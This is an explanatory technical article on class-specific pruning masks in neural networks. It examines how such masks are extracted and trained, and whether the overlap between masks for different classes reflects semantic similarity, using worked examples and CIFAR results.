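# Class-Specific Pruning Masks and Whether Their Overlap Matches Semantic Categories

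## What a pruning mask is, and three things it might show

A pruning mask assigns each weight in a neural network a one if pruning keeps it or a zero if pruning switches it off. Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and reduce the computing they need. Researchers also study how a network works by pruning it separately for each kind of thing it recognises and comparing the masks. In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) made one mask for each of ten kinds of picture and reported that related kinds, such as cat and dog, kept more of the same weights than unrelated ones. They take this as a sign that the pruned parts of the network organise themselves by meaning.

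### A small image classifier

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, and each label is called a class. Lenet-300-100, one of the simplest examples in the pruning literature, sorts the handwritten digits of a collection called MNIST into ten classes. Its input is the brightness of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image. Three layers of units (also called neurons) follow, with 300, 100 and 10 units, and each of the last ten units stands for one digit. A unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. The first layer therefore has 784 × 300 weights, and the whole network has about 266,000. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in thousands of small steps, until the unit for the correct digit usually has the highest value in the last layer.

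Photograph classifiers are mostly convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels. Each channel slides small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the picture and records where a certain pattern occurs. With 3 by 3 grids, a 64-channel layer that takes input from another 64-channel layer has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. A mask can have one entry per weight or one per channel, and dropping a channel drops every weight leading into or out of it. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarises research showing that earlier layers tend to pick up edges and textures, and later layers more abstract features. Cats and trucks both have edges, so we would expect the masks of any two classes to agree more in the early layers than in the late ones.

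Three collections of photographs come up again and again:

- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, with 20 superclasses above them such as "small mammals" and "household furniture". The grouping is rough, and Krizhevsky concedes that mushrooms are not really fruit or vegetables.
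- ImageNet is far larger. The version that most papers use has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs.

### From weights to a mask

Write θ for the list of all the weights in a network and f(x; θ) for the network's output on a picture x. A mask m is a list of the same length. The symbol ⊙ means "multiply entry by entry", so m ⊙ θ is the list of weights with zeros wherever the mask has a zero, and f(x; m ⊙ θ) is the output of what remains. That remainder is a subnetwork. With only six weights, a mask works like this:

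| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights θ | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Subnetwork m ⊙ θ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |

The mask keeps two of the six weights, so its density (the share kept) is one third and its sparsity (the share removed) is two thirds. Stefański and colleagues also use "sparsity" for the share removed, as in "75% sparsity". Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use it for the share that remains, so a sparsity of 25% in their paper means that three quarters of the weights have been removed.

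The mask in the table keeps the two weights furthest from zero. This rule, called magnitude pruning, is the most common way to choose which weights to keep. Removing a small weight should do little harm because it usually changes the next unit's sum very little, although it can still matter if its input is large. A class-specific mask comes from choosing the weights based on one class, for instance by training on pictures of that class before removing the smallest weights. A network with ten classes then has ten masks, m₁ to m₁₀, and ten subnetworks, f(x; m₁ ⊙ θ) to f(x; m₁₀ ⊙ θ), which all use weights from the same list.

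### Iterative magnitude pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Much of the work on class-specific masks borrows a procedure that Frankle and Carbin made well known with a paper at a 2019 conference. They call it iterative pruning, and later papers call it iterative magnitude pruning. For Lenet it runs as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights, θ₀, and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
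3. Find the smallest fifth of the weights that are still in use and set their mask entries to zero.
4. Return the surviving weights to their values in the saved copy.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when the mask is sparse enough.

Removing a fifth of the remaining weights each round leaves 80% after one round, 64% after two, about 21% after seven and about 3.5% after fifteen. Another method is to train once and remove all the weights to be pruned at once. The two methods can produce different masks. In the six-weight example, a first round might remove weights 2 and 4. The other four then train again without them, and their order by size may change. Repeated pruning takes more computation, but Frankle and Carbin found that it produced smaller subnetworks that still worked.

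In earlier experiments, heavily pruned networks trained from the start had learned slowly and ended up less accurate than the full network. The subnetworks that Frankle and Carbin found avoided both problems, provided each weight started from its original value. With 21% of its weights, Lenet reached its lowest validation error (its error on pictures held back from training) 38% sooner than the full network, and with 3.6% it still matched the full network's performance. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning tickets. Their more general lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone, reaches at least the same accuracy in at most the same number of steps. In symbols, there is a mask m with far fewer ones than θ has entries for which f(x; m ⊙ θ₀) trains as well as f(x; θ₀).

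This success seems to depend on the starting weights as well as the mask. When Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random starting weights, the Lenet subnetworks began to fall below the original network's accuracy at a density of 21%, while the winning tickets did not do so until 2.9%.

Later work found cases where the choice of which weights to keep made little difference. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, pruned ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and returned its weights to their starting values. It reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% they got from removing weights at random. Accuracy recovered when they instead rewound the weights to a point early in training. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that for two convolutional networks, ResNet18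 and VGG11, shuffling the mask's entries within each layer, or redrawing the weights, gave accuracy comparable to the winning ticket's. For a small vision transformer (a different design of image network), the gap was wide. In the two convolutional networks, the number of weights kept in each layer seems to matter more than which ones they are. However, the shuffled networks were trained afterwards, which may make up for a bad pattern, whereas a mask on a finished network is applied to fixed weights.

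Comparing masks position by position also makes sense only if their networks' units are in the same order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, moves the mask entries without changing what the network computes. Two networks that start from different random weights will generally have their units in different orders. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) suspected that this is why a mask from one network fails on another. They matched the two networks' units by activity, reordered the mask to fit, and got better accuracy on the second network than with the original mask. So if the cat mask comes from one network and the dog mask from another with a different start, we can't learn anything about cats and dogs by counting the positions the masks share.

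### Two kinds of modularity

People who study how masks differ are usually interested in modularity, the idea that a network divides into parts. The word has two meanings, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

A network is structurally modular if its units fall into groups, with dense or strong connections inside each group and sparse or weak ones between groups. It is functionally modular if it does separate jobs with separate weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) defines a functional module as a subset of weights responsible for a particular job. It uses weights rather than units because two jobs can use the same unit through different weights. Two masks can therefore have no weights in common and still involve all the same units, so differing masks are no evidence of separate groups in the wiring.

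Either kind of modularity would help someone trying to understand a network. Structural modularity would let an analyst study one group at a time, tracking only a few outside influences, and then put the pieces together. Functional modularity would let the analyst go straight to the weights behind one behaviour and change them without disturbing much else. The usual alternative is to study neurons one by one, but Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) point out in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that there are too many neurons for that and that few of them mean anything alone.

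Trained networks show some structural modularity. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper et al., 2021) used an algorithm to split each network into twelve groups while cutting as little connection weight as possible, then repeated this on copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. The ImageNet classifiers it tested split more cleanly than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller convolutional networks were mixed. A mid-sized one trained on CIFAR-10 usually split more cleanly than its shuffled copies only if it was trained with both pruning and dropout, which switches off random units at each step.

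Structural modularity does not guarantee that modules specialise in different functions, as Béna and Goodman (2025) showed with toy networks in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They built each network from two modules, showed each module a different handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between the modules. The usual score for structural modularity, Q, cannot exceed 0.5 with two equal modules. Even when Q was above 0.4, which in their design means that fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist, each module specialised only weakly in its own digit. Strong specialisation appeared only when Q was near its maximum.

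A mask can also miss functional modularity that exists. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to damage one task while sparing another. In one type of network, removing individual units gave no clean separation, a score of 0.00. When they instead described the same activity in new coordinates, each a blend of many units, and removed some of those coordinates, the score rose to 0.47. A mask over weights or channels can likewise only keep or drop individual weights or channels, so heavy overlap between two masks does not prove that two functions are inseparable.

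### Three claims about class-specific masks

Reports on class-specific masks make claims of three different strengths, often in the same paragraph.

- **Difference:** masks for different classes keep different weights.
- **Semantic alignment:** the closer two class labels are in meaning, the more kept weights their masks have in common.
- **Mechanism:** each mask isolates a part of the network that does the job its label names, and a person can understand that part without the rest.

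Pruning twice for the same class, with the training pictures in a different order, will usually give two somewhat different masks. Masks for different classes can also differ without their overlap aligning with semantic categories. Suppose a network has the six weights of the earlier table and three classes, and that in its training photographs cats and trucks mostly stand on grey tarmac while dogs stand on grass. The cat mask keeps weights 1 and 5, the truck mask keeps 1 and 3, and the dog mask keeps 4 and 6. All three masks differ, but the cat mask overlaps with the truck mask and not with the dog mask, because weight 1 responds to grey ground.

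Something similar happens in real networks. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks shared few weights between the pairs, whereas a network organised by operation would have used the same weights for both. In a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several steps), removing the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair to 2% and left the second pair at 100%. The researchers concluded that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

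The overlap between masks can match semantic categories even if the masks don't show how the network recognises each class. Suppose the cat and dog masks have 60% of their kept weights in common, cat and truck have 20%, and the other pairs also overlap more when their classes are closer in meaning. The cat subnetwork, run alone, might still label every picture "cat", in which case it would get every cat right without recognising cats. The alignment would still be real, because pictures of furry animals led the pruning to keep many of the same texture weights. Even a subnetwork that performed well would not prove that its mask had found the mechanism the network learned, since a search for masks can find subnetworks that perform well inside a network with random, untrained weights. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, checked for this before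 using masks as a measure, and found that masks did substantially better on trained networks.

The mechanism claim does not strictly need alignment either, since a network could have one readable mechanism for cats and another for dogs, with no weights in common. It ranks highest because it needs the most evidence. Researchers have to remove parts of the network to see what fails, then explain what the remaining parts do.

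At least one good example of such evidence comes from language models rather than image classifiers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then pruned them separately for each of 20 simple tasks. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The subnetwork for this task had 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to follow by hand. One part detects a quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and a later part copies that information to the end. For their tasks generally, freezing everything outside the subnetwork at its average value left performance intact, while deleting the subnetwork ruined it. For a different task, counting nested brackets, they correctly predicted from the mechanism that long lists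 would cause the model to make mistakes.

That took special training and about a day of a researcher's time for each subnetwork. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how many individual weights have a short description that correctly predicts, on new text, when the weight matters. In two models trained to be sparse, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights did, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary dense models. Class-specific masks mostly come from networks that started out dense, so a mask may well keep 40,000 weights that nobody can explain.

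## Extracting one mask per class from a network already trained

Researchers can search for a post-hoc mask for each class in a trained network without changing its weights. Since all the masks come from one network, we can compare them entry by entry. There are several ways to run the search, and the pictures that guide it matter as much as the formula. For example, a subnetwork chosen using only pictures of cats may classify every picture as a cat.

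### Channel gates that copy the full network

Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, put gates on the channels of three ImageNet classifiers and trained only the gates. Each gate is a number λ that multiplies its channel's output, so a gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged and a gate of 0 switches it off.

The target is the full network's own output for one class. Before a classifier gives probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a raw score z into a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the sigmoid of the full network's score for class c on some picture, and q the sigmoid of the gated network's score. The loss for that picture is

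−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) + γ Σ|λ|

The first two terms, together called the binary cross-entropy, are smallest when q equals p. The last is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the gates. It pushes on a small gate as hard as on a large one, so it can take a gate all the way to zero if the channel makes little difference to the output. The procedure for one class is:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
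2. Collect 1,000 pictures of the class and an equal number drawn at random from the other classes.
3. Adjust the gates to reduce the average loss, with γ = 0.05.
4. Draw new pictures from the other classes and repeat, for five rounds in all.
5. Choose the gates with the lowest loss that also meet a sparsity level of 0.5.

Because the gates are fitted to reproduce the network's outputs rather than the correct labels, they also reproduce its mistakes. If the full network mistakes a certain wolf for a husky, the husky subnetwork should too. This makes sense when the aim is to study the network. A gate can also weaken a channel without removing it, so converting the gates into a mask of zeros and ones requires choosing a cut-off. Wang and colleagues reported that classes closer in meaning had more similar gates.

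### Penalising the information passed between layers

*Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) also puts gates on channels, but derives its loss from information theory. Its method, neural architecture disentanglement (NAD), aims to minimize the information passed from each layer to the next while keeping what the network needs to identify the class.

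Mutual information, written I(a; b), measures how much knowing a tells us about b. Let r_i be the output of layer i in the original network and r̃_i the same output after gating. For each hidden layer, NAD tries to minimise

β · I(r_(i−1); r̃_i) − I(r_i; r̃_i)

The first term penalises information that the gated layer takes from the layer before it, and the second rewards information that it retains about its own original output. Neither is easy to calculate directly. Hu and colleagues derived an upper bound and simplified it until only two squares remained, where μ_i stands for the gates:

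β(μ_i r_i)² + (r_i − μ_i r_i)²

They summed these terms over the layers and added a cross-entropy term for predicting the correct label. For each class, they started from random gates, used a sigmoid to keep every gate between 0 and 1, and made 20 updates using only that class's training images. They then set gates above 0.5 to one and the rest to zero.

With this simplification, for a single channel with a fixed, nonzero output r, the sum of the two squared terms is smallest when μ = 1/(1 + β), whatever the value of r. This favours keeping every active channel if β is below 1 and dropping every one if β is above 1, so the choice between channels must depend mainly on the label term. A channel that outputs zero on every picture of the class affects none of the terms, so its gate keeps its random starting value. Some entries in a NAD mask could therefore be close to random, particularly in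 late layers, where channels respond to fewer kinds of picture.

### Keep-or-drop masks on single weights

Csordás and colleagues trained masks on individual weights. They wanted every mask entry to be exactly 0 or 1, because multiplying weights by numbers in between could change what the network computes. But gradient-based training relies on how the loss would change if an entry moved slightly, and an entry that can only be 0 or 1 can't move slightly. They worked around this with the Gumbel-sigmoid and the straight-through estimator.

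Each weight gets a trainable number l, called a logit, and σ(l) is the probability of keeping the weight. At the start this probability is 0.9. During training, a random draw decides whether each weight stays in. An ordinary coin toss would hide the connection between l and the outcome, so the Gumbel-sigmoid produces the toss from a smooth formula:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature, here set to 1. The program keeps the weight if s is above 0.5 and drops it otherwise. Suppose l = 2.2, which gives a 90% chance of keeping the weight, and U₁ = 0.01 and U₂ = 0.9. Then s is about 0.17, so the program drops the weight this time. All the randomness is in U₁ and U₂, so we can hold them fixed and calculate how s would change if l were slightly larger. Csordás and colleagues proved that s exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly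 σ(l) at any temperature.

The straight-through estimator handles the jump from 0.17 to 0. The network runs with the weight at 0, but the program calculates the adjustment to l as if the mask entry had been 0.17. This adjustment is only approximate, but the errors do not build up from layer to layer because each path back to a logit goes through just one such jump.

The full procedure is:

1. Freeze the weights and choose a target task, such as a subset of the original training pictures.
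2. For each batch of pictures, draw several random masks (usually four to eight) and run a share of the batch through each.
3. Adjust the logits to reduce the task's loss plus a penalty, α times the sum of the logits. The penalty pushes every logit down, so a weight stays likely only if the task needs it.
4. At the end, keep each weight whose probability is above 0.5. Most probabilities finish close to 0 or 1, so the exact cut-off matters little.

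Other researchers have used closely related methods. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied subnetwork probing to language models. This method stretches the range of a noisy sigmoid to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so exact zeros and ones occur during training without a straight-through step. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) used logits and a straight-through step to find subnetworks in a network for steering an underwater vehicle.

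All of these searches involve some randomness. To measure its effect, Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes on the same network, and repeated this for 100 combinations of network and pair. On average, 93% of the weights kept by either mask were kept by both. So repeated searches of one network can produce very similar masks, at least with this method and a small convolutional network.

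It is harder to tell whether a search has found something the network learned. *Double-Scoring* (2026) searched for masks for medical image tasks in a network with frozen random weights, and related tasks still got overlapping masks. That network had learned nothing about medicine, so the overlap must come from the images and the search. Csordás and colleagues tested trained networks by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If the mask had made the masked half compute something new, the unmasked half should not have been able to use the result. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly every case. The exception was a very large network on an addition task. It may have had several ways of computing the answer, and the mask may have cut them in half.

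### Ranking channels by a score

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to score each channel for each class and keep the highest-scoring channels. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) multiplied a channel's average activity on images of the class by an estimate of how strongly that activity affects the class's output.

*DRNet* (2019) scores channels using gates, which it trains separately for each picture for 30 steps so that the gated network matches the full network's output under an L1 penalty. A channel's importance for a class is its average gate value over 100 pictures of that class. A subnetwork for cats and dogs keeps every channel whose importance for either class passes a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 subnetwork with a third of the channels told planes from trucks with 98.85% accuracy, against 99.00% for the full network, when both had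 only those two classes to choose from.

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) showed that training gates separately for each image to reproduce the network's output doesn't necessarily find the critical path, the channels that originally produced that output. A different combination of channels can give the same output, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

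Sayyed and Restuccia (2025), in *SINF*, scored channels by how well they separate classes within a group, such as the five kinds of fish in one of CIFAR-100's superclasses. For each layer, they:

1. run pictures of the group through the frozen network and average each channel's activity over patches of the picture;
2. train a simple linear classifier to tell the group's classes apart from those averages;
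3. score each channel by its weights in that classifier, multiplied by the gradient of the loss (how much the loss would change if the weights moved);
4. keep a fixed percentage of the layer's channels, starting from the highest score.

Every score would be zero at an exact minimum of the loss, because the gradient would be zero there, so the ranking depends partly on where the training of the linear classifier stopped. The method is meant to make networks faster, and it seems to do that well. On CIFAR-100, VGG19 ran in up to 35% less time and lost 0.17 points of accuracy. But we cannot use the masks to test whether the network groups classes by meaning, because the researchers chose the groups by meaning before they made any masks.

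### Weights or channels, and how many to keep

Channels are easier to work with than individual weights. The version of VGG16 in *DRNet* has 14.7 million weights but only about 4,200 convolutional channels, and researchers can visualize what each channel responds to. However, if two classes use the same channel through different weights, their channel masks don't show the difference.

The densities of channel masks and weight masks are not comparable either, because a channel mask removes a larger share of the weights than of the channels. A weight remains only if the channels at both its ends do, so keeping 33% of the channels for planes and trucks left only 11% of the weights, close to 0.33 × 0.33.

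The researcher also has to decide how much to remove. A penalty that is too weak leaves in many weights the class doesn't need, and these are often the same for every class, so the masks look alike. One that is too strong removes weights the class does need. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by training a mask on the whole task. They raised the penalty until accuracy began to drop, lowered it until the subnetwork again had, for example, 95% of the original accuracy, and then used that value for all the partial tasks. Hu and colleagues used the elbow method, trying a range of values and choosing the one where the curve of results bends. *DRNet* used thresholds on CIFAR-10 ranging from 0.006 for VGG16 to 0.0008 for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones.

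With a penalty, masks can differ greatly in size. When Csordás and colleagues masked a network that could both add and multiply, multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, avoided this by giving each weight a trainable score and keeping a fixed share, such as the top 10%. Equal sizes make masks easier to compare, but a fixed share keeps more weights than an easy class needs and may keep too few for a hard one.

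Kingetsu and colleagues also added a loss term that pulls each class's scores towards the average over all classes. They wanted the subnetworks to share weights so that several together would take up less memory. Two masks for MNIST digits, each keeping 10% of the network's weights, together used 17.5% of the weights without the term and 12.2% with it. The extra sharing comes from the loss function, so it isn't evidence of how the original network treats related digits.

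### Which pictures guide the search

Hu and colleagues made each mask using only images of its class. For cats, the search finds a set of channels that is enough for the network to label cat images "cat". The search does not require the resulting subnetwork to label other images differently.

Adding pictures of other classes changes the task to finding channels that are enough to tell cats from those classes, so the result depends on which classes are used. Wang and colleagues drew about 1,000 pictures from the 999 other ImageNet classes in each round, or roughly one per class. The sample for tabby cats therefore included hundreds of vehicles, tools and buildings for every Persian cat. Channels that detect cats in general could work well for both the tabby and Persian cat subnetworks. This sampling probably makes the masks of related classes more alike than they would be if each subnetwork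 had to tell its class from its nearest relatives.

Sayyed and Restuccia, by contrast, score a channel only by how well it tells a class from related classes. A channel that responds equally to all fish gets a low score for the fish group. *DRNet* has a similar option for pairs of classes, which keeps the channels whose importance differs most between the two. For cats and dogs, that would remove a fur detector that both classes use, though the same detector would be very useful for telling cats from trucks.

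The third option is to train a mask on every class except one. Csordás and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, training a control mask on all ten classes and then ten more masks, each with a different class left out. If a weight is in the control mask but not in the mask trained without cats, the network seems to need it only for cats. The researchers kept the control mask on the output layer throughout, because the search could otherwise have just cut the connections to the "cat" output. The missing weights therefore had to come from the layers that detect features.

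Leaving out one class at a time works well for finding weights that belong to one class alone, but poorly for finding what two classes share. If cats and dogs both need a weight, it stays in the mask when either class is left out, because the other still needs it, so it appears on neither class's list of exclusive weights. Comparing the two masks directly doesn't help much, because they share eight of their nine training classes and would overlap heavily whichever two classes we chose.

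### Subnetworks that always give the same answer

A toy example shows how training on one class alone goes wrong. Suppose a network tells cats from trucks, and its last layer has three channels: one for fur, one for strong outlines of any kind, and one for wheels. The raw score for "cat" starts at −3, and each channel adds to it as follows:

| Channel | On a cat photo | On a truck photo |
|---|---|---|
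| Fur | +6 | 0 |
| Outlines | +7 | +7 |
| Wheels | 0 | −9 |

With all three channels on, a cat photo scores 10 and a truck photo scores −5. After the sigmoid, that is a probability of almost 100% that the cat is a cat and 0.7% that the truck is one. Now we apply the loss of Wang and colleagues, with γ = 0.05, but allow only gates of 0 and 1. That leaves eight possible masks:

| Channels kept | Score, cat photo | Score, truck photo | Loss, cats only | Loss, cats and trucks equally |
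|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −3 | 3.05 | 1.56 |
| Fur | 3 | −3 | 0.10 | **0.11** |
| Outlines | 4 | 4 | **0.07** | 2.05 |
| Wheels | −3 | −12 | 3.10 | 1.61 |
| Fur, outlines | 10 | 4 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Fur, wheels | 3 | −12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Outlines, wheels | 4 | −5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| All three | 10 | −5 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

If we train the mask on cats only, the best mask keeps the outline channel, and the subnetwork assigns a 98% probability of "cat" to both cats and trucks. If we train it on cats and trucks equally, the best mask keeps the fur channel, and the probability of "cat" is 95% for cats and 5% for trucks. Testing on cat photos alone would make the outline subnetwork look like the better cat detector.

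The same thing can happen in real networks. Hu and colleagues tested each subnetwork on new pictures of its own class. Average accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.6% for the full VGG16 to 99.9% for its subnetworks, and from 76.1% to 99.9% for ResNet50. They took this to suggest that the subnetworks are closely tied to their classes, but they later acknowledge that a subnetwork can output its target class for any picture, which would be enough for a perfect score on this test. They therefore also tested the subnetworks on collages of four pictures, to see whether a subnetwork's activity falls on the picture of its own class.

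Software engineers who split networks into reusable parts have met the same problem. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, first removed every unit that stayed inactive on all training pictures of one class. The remaining network labelled any input as that class. They then restored some of the units by running pictures of the other classes through the network, using about as many in total as there were of the target class. With 200 classes and 1,000 pictures of the target class, that meant five pictures from each of the other 199. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) reports a similar problem and remedy in networks that process sequences.

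*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the output layer, which was trained with all the channels and produces biased outputs when most of them are removed. The paper adds a small layer that turns the network's scores into a yes or a no, and Kingetsu and colleagues added a similar one. This layer makes the subnetwork more useful but the mask harder to interpret, since it trains on all the outputs and may contribute to the recognition. Training the same layer on top of a random mask with the same density would be a useful control.

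Kingetsu and colleagues ran ten balanced tests on each of their ten MNIST subnetworks, one test per digit. Half the images in each test showed the digit and half showed other digits, so a subnetwork that accepted every image would score 50% on all ten. The subnetwork for zero, with 10% of the weights, scored 98.8% on the test for zeros and about 45% on each of the others. A perfect zero detector would score almost the same on those other tests, 44.4%. In the test for ones, for example, it would wrongly reject every image of a one, which is half the test, and wrongly accept the zeros, which make up a ninth of the remaining half.

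## Training the masks and the weights together

Searching for masks post hoc does not change the network's weights. Other methods make the masks during training and then continue to train the weights under them. This can produce better subnetworks, but they are harder to interpret because the training may have created the separation that the masks show.

### One starting network, many masks

Stefański and colleagues start with one network with random weights θ₀ and divide the training data into K subsets, for example one per class. They make a mask for each subset using Frankle and Carbin's iterative pruning, training on that subset and resetting the surviving weights to their values in θ₀ after each round. All the runs start from the same weights, so it makes sense to compare the masks position by position.

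The second stage, joint retraining, fixes the masks and trains one shared list of weights, θ. The program takes a batch from the first subset, then one from the second, and so on, repeating batches from the smaller subsets so that each gets the same number of updates. For a batch from subset k, the update is

θ ← θ − η(∇L ⊙ m_k)

∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Multiplying by m_k cancels the update for every weight that mask k drops.

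Suppose the cat mask in the earlier six-weight network keeps weights 1 and 5, the truck mask keeps weights 1 and 3, and η is 0.1. If a batch of cats gives a gradient of 0.5 for weight 1 and −0.2 for weight 5, weight 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and weight 5 rises from −0.7 to −0.68. If a batch of trucks then gives a gradient of −0.3 for weight 1 and 0.4 for weight 3, weight 1 rises to 0.88 and weight 3 falls from 0.4 to 0.36. After thousands of batches, weight 5 will suit cats, weight 3 will suit trucks, and weight 1 will be a compromise between the two classes.

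Sun, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Sharing Architectures for Multiple Tasks*, used nearly the same method for labelling parts of speech, finding names and marking phrases. On one standard dataset, the shared network beat separately trained networks on all three tasks, with about 396,000 weights instead of 1.6 million. They also found that pruning from a random start was sensitive to the order of the training data. Training the network briefly on all the tasks before making any masks reduced this sensitivity and made two masks for the same task more alike. Stefański and colleagues reset to random weights, so their masks may vary more from run to run.

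Sun and colleagues expected closely related tasks to end up with similar masks. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists this among the assumptions behind sparse subnetworks. *Routing the Lottery* is unusual in comparing the overlap between masks with a measure of meaning.

### The tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For their image experiments, Stefański and colleagues used a cut-down GhostNet, a compact convolutional network. They kept its first layer and the next nine blocks, which left about 126,000 prunable weights. The masks cover only the convolutional layers, so the final classifier and some smaller components stay unpruned.

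Each subnetwork is a yes/no classifier for its own class. In the image experiments, according to an appendix, each training batch had as many pictures from outside the class as from inside it. The paper's main description mentions training only on the class's own subset, which would encourage the subnetwork to answer "yes" to everything. Pruning removed 4,096 weights at a time, so a mask needed about 23 removals to reach 75% sparsity.

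The researchers split CIFAR-10 into ten subsets, one per class. They grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into eight clusters by the meaning of their names, using the text encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The "People & objects" cluster has 28 classes and "Fruits" has four. Some clusters combine dissimilar classes. "People & objects" includes babies, beds and skyscrapers, and dinosaurs are grouped with aquatic animals.

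There were two baselines, both pruned with iterative magnitude pruning. One was a single network with one mask for all classes. The other was a set of separate yes/no networks that shared no weights after training began. The table gives results at 25%, 50% and 75% sparsity, in that order:

| Data | Method | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | Weights kept (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
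| CIFAR-10 | Routing the Lottery | 0.781, 0.778, 0.772 | 0.821, 0.810, 0.816 | 0.282, 0.276, 0.257 | 103, 72, 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 0.711, 0.711, 0.732 | 0.480, 0.480, 0.518 | 0.479, 0.478, 0.515 | 94, 63, 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate networks | 0.712, 0.710, 0.760 | 0.701, 0.702, 0.766 | 0.233, 0.222, 0.262 | 944, 629, 314 |
| CIFAR-100 | Routing the Lottery | 0.765, 0.751, 0.759 | 0.764, 0.729, 0.754 | 0.298, 0.290, 0.289 | 108, 76, 40 |
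| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 0.722, 0.707, 0.742 | 0.420, 0.421, 0.463 | 0.450, 0.463, 0.522 | 94, 63, 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Separate networks | 0.712, 0.700, 0.744 | 0.660, 0.637, 0.732 | 0.276, 0.271, 0.286 | 944, 629, 314 |

Recall is the share of a class's pictures that its subnetwork accepts. Precision is the share of accepted pictures that belong to the class. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of pictures from other classes that the subnetwork rejects.

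### What the low precision means

At 25% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the average subnetwork has a recall of 0.821 and a balanced accuracy of 0.781, which implies that it accepts about 26% of pictures from other classes. The test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so a cat subnetwork with these average scores would accept 821 of the 1,000 cat pictures and about 2,300 of the 9,000 others.

The precision of 0.282 is low partly because other classes outnumber cats nine to one. On a test with equal numbers of cats and other pictures, the same subnetwork would have a precision of about 0.76. It is still a poor cat detector, because it classifies a quarter of the other pictures as cats.

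The averages don't show which pictures the subnetwork accepts. The 2,300 could include every dog, every deer and a third of the horses, which would make it an animal detector, or they could be spread about equally across all nine classes. If the cat and dog subnetworks are both animal detectors, their masks might well overlap because the two do almost the same job. A table of how often each subnetwork accepts each class would show whether this is the case, and it would be easy to produce.

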